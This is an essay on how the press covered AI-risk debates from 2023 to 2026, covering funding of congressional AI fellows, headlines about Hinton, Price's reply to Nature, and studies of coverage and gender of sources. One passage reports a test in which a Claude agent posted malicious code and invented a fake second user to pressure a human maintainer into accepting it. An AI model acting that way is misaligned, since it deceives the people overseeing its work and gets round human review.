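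The funding deserves scrutiny even if nobody is greedy or dishonest, because a sincere donor can be wrong, and a senator who hears the same warning from five advisers may not realise that one foundation has paid all five. Disclosure would be just as important if the warning were true. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy experts in Congress through a separate foundation. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had an interest.

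Other outlets retold the story in their own terms. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described a group "covertly wielding influence" and called this a reminder of how vulnerable the government was to special interests. The Daily Caller News Foundation added that the billionaire was "left-wing". The Chronicle of Philanthropy had described the same fellowship as a way to "bridge the gap" between policy and technology. "Covertly" was too strong for the fellowship, because Horizon's website listed many of the placements. The word better suited another episode, in which a RAND researcher circulated a licensing plan and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was not final.

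In December, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay six more AI fellows in the Senate. The companies provided about 35% of the funding for the programme, which a former Microsoft executive had proposed over dinner. Stretton objected to this arrangement too. Horizon had contributed $150,000 to the programme, so the two networks overlapped.

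### Believers or lobbyists

Around the end of the year, Politico published *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the habits of effective altruists in Washington. It described a "small army of adherents" with the fervour of "religious converts", and quoted an unnamed researcher who called it "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult" and recalled its members as white, male vegans who ran marathons. She also found it suspicious that they tended to go by three initials. Other observers mentioned a shared house in Northwest Washington and polyamorous relationships.

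Some of these details may help readers understand how a small group stays close. None of them is evidence of improper influence, and young staff in Washington often share houses. "Infiltration" also suggests that people entered under false pretences, but most of the article is about people who said openly that AI might kill everyone.

Politico's article gave two theories of motive that are hard to reconcile. One is that effective altruists are sincere to the point of fanaticism. The other, which it attributed to many researchers, is that the movement's billionaire backers want to distract Washington from bias and privacy and to protect leading AI firms from competition. Both could be true if cynical donors were paying sincere believers, but the article offered more evidence for sincerity. Representative Ted Lieu, who was unsure about the danger, said of those who warned him, "I believe that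 they believe what they're saying." He complained that very few of them also asked him to regulate biased face recognition.

That criticism is stronger than the remarks about vegans because it concerns what the movement asked lawmakers to do. Senator Cory Booker made a similar criticism. Like Chowdhury, he worried about the lack of diversity on the extinction-risk side, but he also pointed out that AI was already sorting people's CVs.

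An anonymous researcher complained that Washington had "skipped entirely" over research on whether there is any risk. Raji objected to a study suggesting that chatbots could help people make biological weapons, arguing that anyone could find the same information on Google. This was a useful, specific objection about the models of 2023, and experiments could test it, but it did not address the possibility that later models would do more than repeat what a search engine finds.

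Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that data on catastrophes is always limited "because they haven't happened yet". He noted that critics had called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative before COVID. Speculative dangers can be real, as that one was, though many never arrive. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, said that people who accused it of creating a distraction were "full of it" and called concern about bias in face recognition a "major distraction" itself. His remarks gave the article an example of the contempt that ethics researchers complained about.

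### The eminent version

Coverage of Hinton gave a different impression of the same fear. Metz's article on his departure from Google presented him as a famous scientist with a troubled conscience, and interviewers first asked him how AI might kill people. Tiku's article contained both portraits. She traced the fear of rogue AI to thought experiments at the "fringes of tech culture" near the beginning, then called Bengio and Hinton "godfathers" of the field near the end and used their warnings to explain why Mukobi's ideas had begun to spread.

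Politico's coverage of the extinction statement shows how much it matters which signatories a reporter names. Bordelon correctly mentioned that some people in effective altruism had signed it and that its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Many other reporters described it, just as accurately, as a warning from Hinton and Bengio. Readers would probably ask who had paid for the statement if they read Bordelon's description, and whether it was correct if they read the other.

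The press had fair reasons to treat these people differently. Hinton had helped invent the technology, and he wasn't funding Senate staff. A foundation that pays their salaries deserves questions about its money that a retired scientist does not. But those questions are about influence. The claim that nobody knows how to control a smarter machine is equally true or false whether Hinton or a 23-year-old club organiser makes it, although Hinton is better placed to judge it.

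### The portraits in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, turned the description of a network run by billionaires into a political attack, blaming Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune's Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had counted more than $1 billion in donations for work on existential risk. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

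Weiss-Blatt's donation total can't show that the donations caused the difference between the two countries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. He added that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

The Post returned to the subject in April 2026, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The recruits were now video makers, who had to devote 60% of their output during an eight-week fellowship to AI's effects on society. Much else was familiar, including wealthy donors, a party-like gathering in Berkeley, and a speaker who arrived on inline skates to discuss a "more theoretical topic". But this article also covered money on the other side,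 including political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI that used "doomer" as an insult.

The article stated that most AI experts saw "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The word "imminent" is important because the survey cited in the Post's own guide to the camps suggested that many researchers took the longer-term danger seriously. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

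On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, CNN) treated the warning as serious but "not new". Bret Baier interviewed him on Fox News. PBS (2026) reported that he was echoing concerns from inside and outside the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described his worry about the pursuit of "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity". That wording could be Coxon's view or the newspaper's, and it does not call the risks "hypothetical".

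Coxon was not eminent, so the coverage of him shows that a warning no longer needed a famous scientist behind it. It helped that he had worked at the companies he accused and that colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Politico treated links to Anthropic as a reason for suspicion in 2023, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) used them as a credential. An employee can be better informed than outsiders and also more likely to exaggerate the power of the company's product.

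Lichtenberg offered another explanation: Americans had turned against data centres and were more willing to hear bad news about AI. He warned that a belief can spread simply because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience did not make him more credible than Hinton had been in 2023.

Some coverage still mocked the people who feared extinction. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* called his post a "loud prophecy of doom". Coxon told Time that the label "doomer" was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives had said in public. The Daily Wire complained, with some justification, that much of the coverage left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. It also claimed that he had joined intending to quit. Gizmodo reported that he had left before his shares vested, so he would not profit if his warnings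 raised the company's value.

In November Hinton hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who had developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He described a test in which a Claude agent had posted malicious code, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. The example weakens Edwards's reassurance from 2023, because the agent tried to get around the human in the loop, though it doesn't show that AI could take over the world.

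The coverage was mostly respectful. Field (2026) called both men "AI pioneers" in *'Sock puppets'*, published by Forbes Australia. Gibbs (2026) clearly explained to Newsweek's readers how an AI might set people against each other, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists an insurer, Manulife, and a telecoms company, Telus, among the sponsors, in sharp contrast to the group houses of the earlier features.

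Field three times called Christiano a former OpenAI employee but did not mention that he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which Wells (2026) told his readers at the start of *Driverless*. Politico had rightly looked for this kind of connection in 2023. The Next Web put Christiano's board seat in the headline of an article by Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The article also reported his view that AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now".

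## What the headlines said

In May 2023 most headline writers called Hinton "the godfather of AI". People on news sites see many headlines for every article they open, so the nickname probably reached far more of them than his reasons for worrying did.

### Two headlines for one article

The New York Times ran Metz's article on Hinton as "He Warns of Risks of A.I. He Helped Create" in print and as *“The Godfather of A.I.” Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023) online. In both, the warning comes from one man. Neither headline names a danger, so readers could imagine extinction, unemployment or fake photographs.

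Hinton had told Metz about all three. According to Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he expected fake images to confuse people in the near future and thought AI might later eliminate jobs and even humanity. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, summed up the interview in the same order, with misinformation first and a threat to humanity "eventually". So Metz's article covered near-term harms, but Hinton's main worries did not include discrimination and surveillance, the ethics side's best-known subjects.

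Other outlets varied in whether and how they specified the danger. Fortune (2023) stressed Hinton's regret and his fear that "bad actors" would misuse AI. The subheading of Business Post's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of immediate danger* mentioned both misinformation and chatbots exceeding human intelligence, but only misinformation was immediate. The BBC and the Independent, in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers* (Shirreff, 2023), referred only to unspecified "dangers".

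The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Hinton had told the New York Times of "profound risks to society and humanity". Those words come from the first sentence of the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed. This small error made him sound like a supporter of the pause campaign.

Hinton himself had a different objection to Metz's article. In a tweet that Neowin quotes in full, he denied that he had left Google in order to criticise it. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included this denial near the top. The distinction between criticising Google and speaking freely about AI is too fine for most headlines, and "Leaves Google and Warns of Danger" makes it easy to assume that the danger is at Google.

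Fortune's headline for O'Brien's article described grim warnings from AI "luminaries" and added that "not everyone thinks the situation is so dire". But Margaret Mitchell, whom O'Brien quoted, did think the situation was serious. She complained that Hinton was skipping over the serious part. The headline writer turned a disagreement about which dangers mattered into one about how much danger there was.

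The Christian Science Monitor's headline, *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, covered Hinton's warning about misuse, while present harms appeared only in the article below it. The article reported that researchers had long worried about racial and gender bias in AI, including in language models, and quoted Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, on the need for a "nonexploitative future with technology".

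### The godfather

In 2019 Hinton had shared the title with Bengio and Yann LeCun. After the three won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Vanian (2019) called them the "godfathers of deep learning" in *Eye on A.I*. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, underlies today's AI. The University of Toronto, in *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, wrote only that people "sometimes" called him the godfather of that field.

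By May 2023, headlines were calling Hinton the "godfather of AI", although he had earlier been one of three "godfathers of deep learning". The field is decades older than the work that made him famous, so the new title exaggerates his role. It also suggests that AI's inventor has spoken, and hides a disagreement that a headline about all three men would have had to mention. LeCun, who had an equal claim to the original title, thought the fear of extinction was nonsense.

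The nickname was useful evidence that Hinton knew a great deal about how neural networks learn, which is relevant to whether anyone could control a smarter one. It was weaker evidence of his judgement about labour markets or elections. It also made for a good story, in which a father fears his own child, and many headlines used it, including Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Hinton's critics used it too, including Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, who called him the "godfather of AI" in a piece that dismissed such warnings as "sci-fi" presented as science.

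### Headlines on the extinction statement

On 30 May the New York Times headline was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The BBC's was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", and the Guardian's was "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts".

The Guardian's headline is closest to the statement, which was a recommendation about priorities. The other two presented it as a prediction about what AI could do, which is partly fair, since nobody would ask governments to reduce a risk they thought was zero. The choice between "industry leaders" and "experts" probably mattered more. Both descriptions were accurate, because chief executives and professors had signed, but readers are more likely to ask why people keep building a product they fear when the headline calls them industry leaders.

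None of the three headlines mentions present harms, and neither does the statement's single sentence. But the Center for AI Safety published a preamble with it that acknowledged other serious risks, as *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out a day later. This critical reply also asked whether the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. That is a good question for a chief executive. A signatory could answer that the danger is some years away but preparing for it will also take years, so the work would be urgent even if the catastrophe is not imminent.

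Later summaries were less precise. NPR introduced an interview with Metz by mentioning an open letter in which experts warned that AI "could destroy humanity". This could refer to either the pause letter or the extinction statement. In June, TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted.

In August, TIME published an essay by two researchers, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), whose headline mentioned both kinds of danger. The rest of the title added that people should "talk about present harms too".

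### Nature and Huw Price

In June 2023 the leading scientific journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The headline mentions present harms, and it names no experts because the editors were giving their own opinion. It also matched the content of the editorial. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the conclusion, in which the editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for "serious discussion about actual risks". The editors endorsed the distraction hypothesis, comparing the doomsday talk to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

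Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, began his reply within a month. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) was the first version, and Price published the later one alone. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency-room doctors follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing one heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. For the same reason, Price thinks people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk have to prove more than people who want to investigate it.

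Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 engineers warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the figure at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, might offer a suitable standard for AI. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

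Nature's editors would have needed a great deal of confidence. Even if the median researcher's estimate of 10% in the survey the Washington Post cited was a thousand times too high, the remaining risk would be 1 in 10,000, still a thousand times worse than Price's airline standard.

Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody can calculate an objective probability for an AI catastrophe. He replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The second is that his rule would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI catastrophe are not tiny and come from leading scientists in the field, though he concedes that other leading scientists disagree. This disagreement only slightly weakens his argument, because an outsider who can't tell which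 experts are right should not treat the risk as zero.

Price argues convincingly that extinction should be taken seriously, but less convincingly about how much anyone should talk about it. Nature's editors could accept that the risk deserves research and still think it had received too many headlines. If talk of doomsday weakens regulation, it could even make extinction more likely. The claim that it weakens regulation is about how audiences react, and researchers later tested part of it by showing people headlines. Price's simplest point doesn't depend on whether that claim is true. He sees no reason to stop discussing either kind of risk, because governments have to regulate both.

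### How much alarm there was

These are a few of thousands of headlines, and people remember them partly because they were striking. Researchers have studied larger samples, but most measured alarm about AI in general rather than the dispute between doomers and ethicists.

Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) looked for recurring themes in the headlines of 671 British news items from January to May 2023. They found that headlines were often sensational and tended to warn of "impending dangers", and that only 13% concerned positive uses of AI, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Roe and Perkins also found headlines that tried to explain the technology, so the other 87% were not necessarily frightening. An "impending danger" could be anything from students cheating on essays to the end of the world.

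For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined the text of 5,846 articles mentioning AI. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian) and covered the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for example, it would mark a warning, a speaker and a topic.

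The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Warnings rose from 37 occurrences to 845, and their share of all labels tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose more modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the release, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it.

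This is good evidence that coverage became more alarmed, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the change. The second period also included the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The mix of outlets changed too. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first period, and the Indian sites had published very little about AI before ChatGPT. Some of the increase in warnings may have come from outlets new to the subject, while those already covering it changed less.

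Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of AI articles mentioning artificial general intelligence was about 1.9% in both periods, but the number rose from 15 to 100, so a general reader would have met the idea nearly seven times as often. This is only a rough guide to coverage of extinction risk, since an article can mention general intelligence without mentioning extinction, but it suggests that much of the new alarm was about other things. The study also found many more sentences about fraud and abuse in the later period, and about twice the share of vague threats.

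In May 2023, the Columbia Journalism Review measured coverage using databases of online and television news. Online coverage grew quickly in January and February, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The business channel CNBC covered chatbots most, and CNN and Fox News covered ChatGPT more than MSNBC did. Within six months, ChatGPT was receiving about as much attention as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, and far more than virtual reality or deepfakes. These counts show how much coverage there was, but they don't distinguish articles about extinction from articles about office software.

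### Which risks the press covered

Two papers from 2025 come closer to comparing the two sides' subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the harms in each article and sort them into categories.

The model classified 16,312 articles, or 38% of the total, as reporting harms. Of those, 25.3% reported economic harm, 18.5% the use of AI to deceive and manipulate people, 13.0% discrimination or bias, and 7.24% existential risks, a category that included loss of control as well as extinction. So discrimination and bias, the ethics side's best-known subject, appeared almost twice as often as the extinction-risk side's, and existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all the articles about AI.

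These figures have weaknesses. Allaham and colleagues checked the model against 1,060 harms that people had sorted by hand and found that it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. The sample covers almost three years, so the spring of 2023 may have looked quite different. The count also ignores prominence, so a front-page story about human extinction counts the same as a paragraph about biased hiring software near the end of a business article. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction had crowded bias out of the news.

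*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a different set of categories for 12,385 articles from six countries that reported harms. The model sorted harms much more accurately this time. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that reported four kinds of risk. An article can count in several columns.

| Country | Discrimination and toxic content | System safety, failures and limitations | Malicious use | Social, economic and environmental harm |
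|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.2 | 20.1 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| United Kingdom | 21.2 | 18.9 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| India | 15.5 | 14.8 | 34.6 | 28.9 |
| Australia | 20.5 | 14.4 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| Israel | 25.9 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 25.2 |
| South Africa | 24.3 | 18.4 | 32.5 | 44.7 |

The Israeli and South African figures come from fewer than 300 articles each, so they are less certain than the American ones, which come from nearly 8,000.

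The two columns are poor measures of how much coverage the ethics side and the extinction-risk side received, as the American results by political leaning show. Allaham and colleagues found discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. But the right-wing outlets were often complaining about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour. The left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. Of these stories, only those in the left-wing outlets are about the subject Gebru and Buolamwini work on.

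The safety category has the same problem. Safety coverage in left-wing outlets was mostly about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind. In the 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues also found existential risk more often in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%). The right-wing part of the American sample is small, with fewer than 500 articles. Roe and Perkins found no strong political split in British headlines, so the pattern may not hold outside the United States.

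### Panic or promotion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who later added up the donations behind work on existential risk, accused the press of spreading panic. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, from April 2023, she wrote that tabloid headlines about a "psycho chatbot" were funny, but that prestigious outlets had begun promoting "the same level of populist scaremongering". Her two examples were a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which she identified by its line about airstrikes. Outside contributors wrote both pieces, so they show what opinion editors chose to publish, not how reporters covered AI. Her definition of a doomer also included "making up fake scenarios", which assumes that the scenarios are false.

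Her later article in Freethink gives better evidence about incentives. A Guardian writer reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases. A Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story the day it came out, according to its writer. Editors who see such numbers have a reason to commission more of the same. Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters rarely explain who funds the people issuing warnings. That may be true of routine news stories, but Huet, Tiku and Bordelon wrote about the funding at length in 2023.

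She also cites the Columbia Journalism Review as finding "extreme utopian and dystopian depictions" in early coverage, but the Review had measured only its volume. The description of extremes came from an interview with Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, who was explaining how coverage of new technologies usually develops.

Others interviewed for the same article had nearly the opposite complaint. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said that coverage "tends to be led by what the companies say". Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, said reporters had neglected how much money and power a few investors stood to gain. This complaint has a longer history. Ryazanov and colleagues note that most studies of coverage before ChatGPT had found it positive overall.

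The samples from 2025 allow a rough test of whether coverage was "panic" or "promotion", and neither word fairly describes these articles as a whole. In the 27-country sample, 38% of articles reported at least one harm, another 38% reported some effect of AI but no harm (presumably only good effects), and 24% reported no effect. In the six-country sample, about 40% reported a harm and 27% reported only good effects.

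Weiss-Blatt was right that warnings increased sharply in early 2023, and the British headlines also support her. But Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites such as the New York Times and the Washington Post, so their figures can't test her charge against prestigious outlets. For coverage as a whole, the data fit the complaint about promotion somewhat better, since most articles about AI reported no harm and very few mentioned extinction. Headlines may also have been gloomier than the articles beneath them, but none of these researchers compared the headlines and text of the same articles.

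A single article can also be both alarming and promotional. Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times argued, in a passage Weiss-Blatt quotes in Techdirt, that OpenAI benefits when people believe its product could "remake — or unmake" the world. If he was right, a chief executive's warning about extinction may both frighten readers and impress investors. Researchers would classify an article reporting that warning as alarm if they counted words about danger, but as promotion if they counted company sources.

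## Who was quoted and who was left out

On 25 November 2023, days after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, the Guardian published "Where are all the 'godmothers' of AI?" by Luba Kassova, who studies women's place in the news with the consultancy AKAS. The question came from Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting. In the text that Simon Fraser University reposted, Kassova wrote that news about AI in English-speaking countries had quoted men 3.7 times as often as women that year. Women made up 18% of technology news editors in Britain and 23% in the United States.

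AKAS did not count opinions, so its 3.7 figure does not measure how the press treated the ethics side, although the best-known ethics researchers were women. The figure also needs some care as a measure of gender.

### Counting "he said" and "she said"

AKAS used GDELT, a searchable database of online news from around the world. AKAS finds the articles on a subject, counts how often "he said" and "she said" appear in them, and divides the count for "she said" by the total for both. If "he said" appears 3.7 times for every "she said", women's share is about 21%. *From Outrage to Opportunity* (Kassova, 2022), an earlier study of news about leadership, explains the method.

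Counting "he said" and "she said" is fast enough for huge numbers of articles and doesn't require anyone to decide who counts as an expert. It is also better than counting every pronoun, as the GDELT Project did for television news. GDELT called the result a "useful, albeit limited" proxy, because "he" and "she" can refer to journalists, guests or the people in the story. Adding "said" excludes most people who are talked about but not quoted. But the method still doesn't distinguish a woman quoted as a computer scientist from one quoted because somebody faked her photograph.

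The search also misses anyone the reporter names at every quotation instead of using a pronoun. If an article follows four of Hinton's remarks with "he said" and four of Bender's with "Bender said", the search counts four for Hinton and none for Bender. Over many thousands of articles, these differences should roughly cancel out if reporters use names and pronouns in the same way for men and women. AKAS (2022) called its keyword searches "relatively crude" because they ignore the context in which a word appears. Kassova (2024) wrote in *Women's voices and issues are not being heard in UK general election* that the database tracked more than 2,000 British news sources but seemed to lack the Sun and the Financial Times.

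The figures for editors are harder to judge. Her Guardian article gave no totals, so 18% could mean 2 editors out of 11 or 90 out of 500. AKAS had identified editors' gender in its 2022 work mainly from photographs and pronouns, and admitted that asking the editors would have been more accurate. The percentages also don't show that male editors caused the gap in quotations, although editors help decide what counts as a technology story.

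A few very famous men could account for much of the ratio. Kassova found that online articles about AI mentioned Altman twice as often as 42 women on TIME's list of influential people combined. (TIME's own count was 41 women and nonbinary people.) She was counting mentions rather than quotations, and OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman, which would have put any chief executive in the news. Still, Maite Taboada, who runs a project at Simon Fraser University that tracks the gender of people in the news, told Kassova that Altman had dominated the discussion since launching ChatGPT, particularly on regulation.

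Kassova later showed how to test whether a few prominent people account for the gap. In the first weeks of the 2024 British election campaign, the press quoted 2.74 men for every woman. When she left out every article that mentioned a main party leader, the ratio fell to 2.2, so the leaders explained part of the gap but not most of it. The same test would be useful for AI coverage. For example, if there were 370 quotations from men for every 100 from women, and Altman and Musk supplied 70 of the 370, the ratio without them would be 3 to 1.

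### What to compare the ratio with

AI is a mostly male field, so nobody should expect reporters to quote equal numbers of men and women from it. The share of women depends on who is counted. The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys' club* cites a 2018 study of 4,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, of whom 12% were women. This Week Health's *The women in AI making a difference*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that women make up 16% of university teachers of AI and hold 26% of jobs in analytics and AI. The World Economic Forum's *Women in AI* (2025) reports that women make up 25% to 30% of the AI workforce but less than 15% of its executives.

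Women accounted for 21% of quotations, more than their share of conference authors, professors or executives, but less than their share of all AI workers. A reporter who calls only professors and chief executives could quote women 21% of the time without being biased against the women in those groups.

That doesn't excuse the press, because reporters also choose where to look for experts. A story about software that assesses housing applicants could quote a lawyer, a caseworker or a tenant, and the proportion of women at AI conferences doesn't determine how many of them are women. Reporters can also favour men in fields where most workers are women. *The media still quote men more often than women* (Hochstrasser, 2026) describes a study of Australian health news from 2018 to 2022, in which the journalism researcher Kathryn Shine and two colleagues found that men were overrepresented as sources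 even though women were 75% of the health workforce. Many senior doctors and officials may be men, but reporters could also quote less senior health workers.

For comparison, about one in four people in the news generally were women, according to the latest Global Media Monitoring Project, as reported in The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men*. That share had barely changed in 15 years. King's College London's *Gender balance of expert sources* (2018) found that 23% of the experts in a week of online articles from the main British outlets were women.

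The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), the largest recent count of AI news, covers more than 78,000 American articles. It found that journalists cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women and named men in headlines 14.6 times as often. The table converts these ratios into women's share of the total.

| What the researchers counted | Place and date | Men per woman | Women's share |
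|---|---|---|---|
| "He said" and "she said" in AI news (Kassova) | English-speaking countries, 2023 | 3.7 | 21% |
| "He said" and "she said" in news about leadership (Kassova) | Worldwide, 2021 | 3.0 | 25% |
| People quoted in election news (Kassova) | Britain, 2024 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Experts in eight kinds of news (King's College London) | Britain, 2018 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Experts in AI news (Shorenstein Center) | United States, published 2026 | 4.3 | 19% |
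| People named in AI headlines (Shorenstein Center) | United States, published 2026 | 14.6 | 6% |

AI news was slightly more male than other news in 2023, but most of the imbalance was not specific to AI. Women were 29 percentage points short of half in AI news and 25 points short in the leadership study, which used the same method.

The fall from 21% to 19% is not evidence of a trend, because the two studies covered different countries and counted different things, but the gap had clearly not closed by 2026. The difference between the people named in headlines and those used as experts is more informative. A headline usually names someone who has done something newsworthy, such as launch a product or sue a rival, and in AI that person is often a chief executive. A reporter who needs an expert can choose among thousands of people, yet the ratio among experts was more than four to one.

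### Twelve men in the New York Times

Eight days after Kassova's article, on 3 December 2023, the New York Times published "Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement" by J. Edward Moreno. It named twelve people, all men: Altman, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Hinton, Reid Hoffman, Musk, Satya Nadella, Larry Page, Peter Thiel, Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg.

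The technology journalist Kara Swisher replied the same day. "You could come up with no women," she asked the newspaper, adding that she had "binders of them", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI experts are roasting the NYT list of 'who's who' in AI* (2023). She first named Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet learned from those pictures to recognise objects far better than earlier programs, which set off the present boom. The Times credited Hinton, who had helped to build AlexNet, but left out Li.

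VentureBeat reported that Li shared Swisher's post but otherwise revealed little about what she thought. The outlet's writer, a woman who covers AI, called the list "rather silly" but thought it was a symptom of a larger problem. At one recent conference, the only women on any panel had been on hers, and another panel she moderated had no women. The Conversation pointed out that the list appeared less than a week after news that a software conference had put a fake, computer-generated woman on its programme.

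Jasmine Moradi's petition *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List* asked for an immediate correction. Moradi, who hosts a podcast about women in technology, hoped for a million signatures and got 445. The "list of women in AI" she appended includes Li, Gebru, Buolamwini and Margaret Mitchell, but also Bengio, Judea Pearl and Kai-Fu Lee, who are men. The Times does not seem to have responded publicly to its critics.

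The newspaper had little excuse for overlooking Li, since Princeton University had announced in September that she and Amodei were on TIME's list of a hundred. Moreno's list was much shorter, at twelve names, but its subject was the people who had fuelled AI for more than a decade, including researchers. A list of twelve company leaders might well have had no women, because women hold few of the top jobs at AI companies.

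Critics of the list focused on gender and mostly overlooked how many of the twelve people on it were in business. Ten were founders, executives or investors, and the other two were Hinton and Yudkowsky, who both feared extinction. The list left out Bengio and LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton. It also left out everyone who warned mainly about present harms, including men such as Arvind Narayanan as well as women such as Gebru. Leaving out critics of AI is partly excusable because the title was about the dawn of AI, which they didn't bring about, but Yudkowsky was also a critic and was included for his influence on people who built AI.

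In 2024 TechCrunch began a series of interviews with women in AI. Wiggers and Davis wrote in *The women in AI making a difference* that the series would give these women their "overdue time in the spotlight", and cited the Times article as an example of how women had been overlooked. TechCrunch's *What we've learned from the women behind the AI revolution* mentions conversations with Irene Solaiman, who led global policy at the AI company Hugging Face, Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, later published its own list of women and said more lists would follow.

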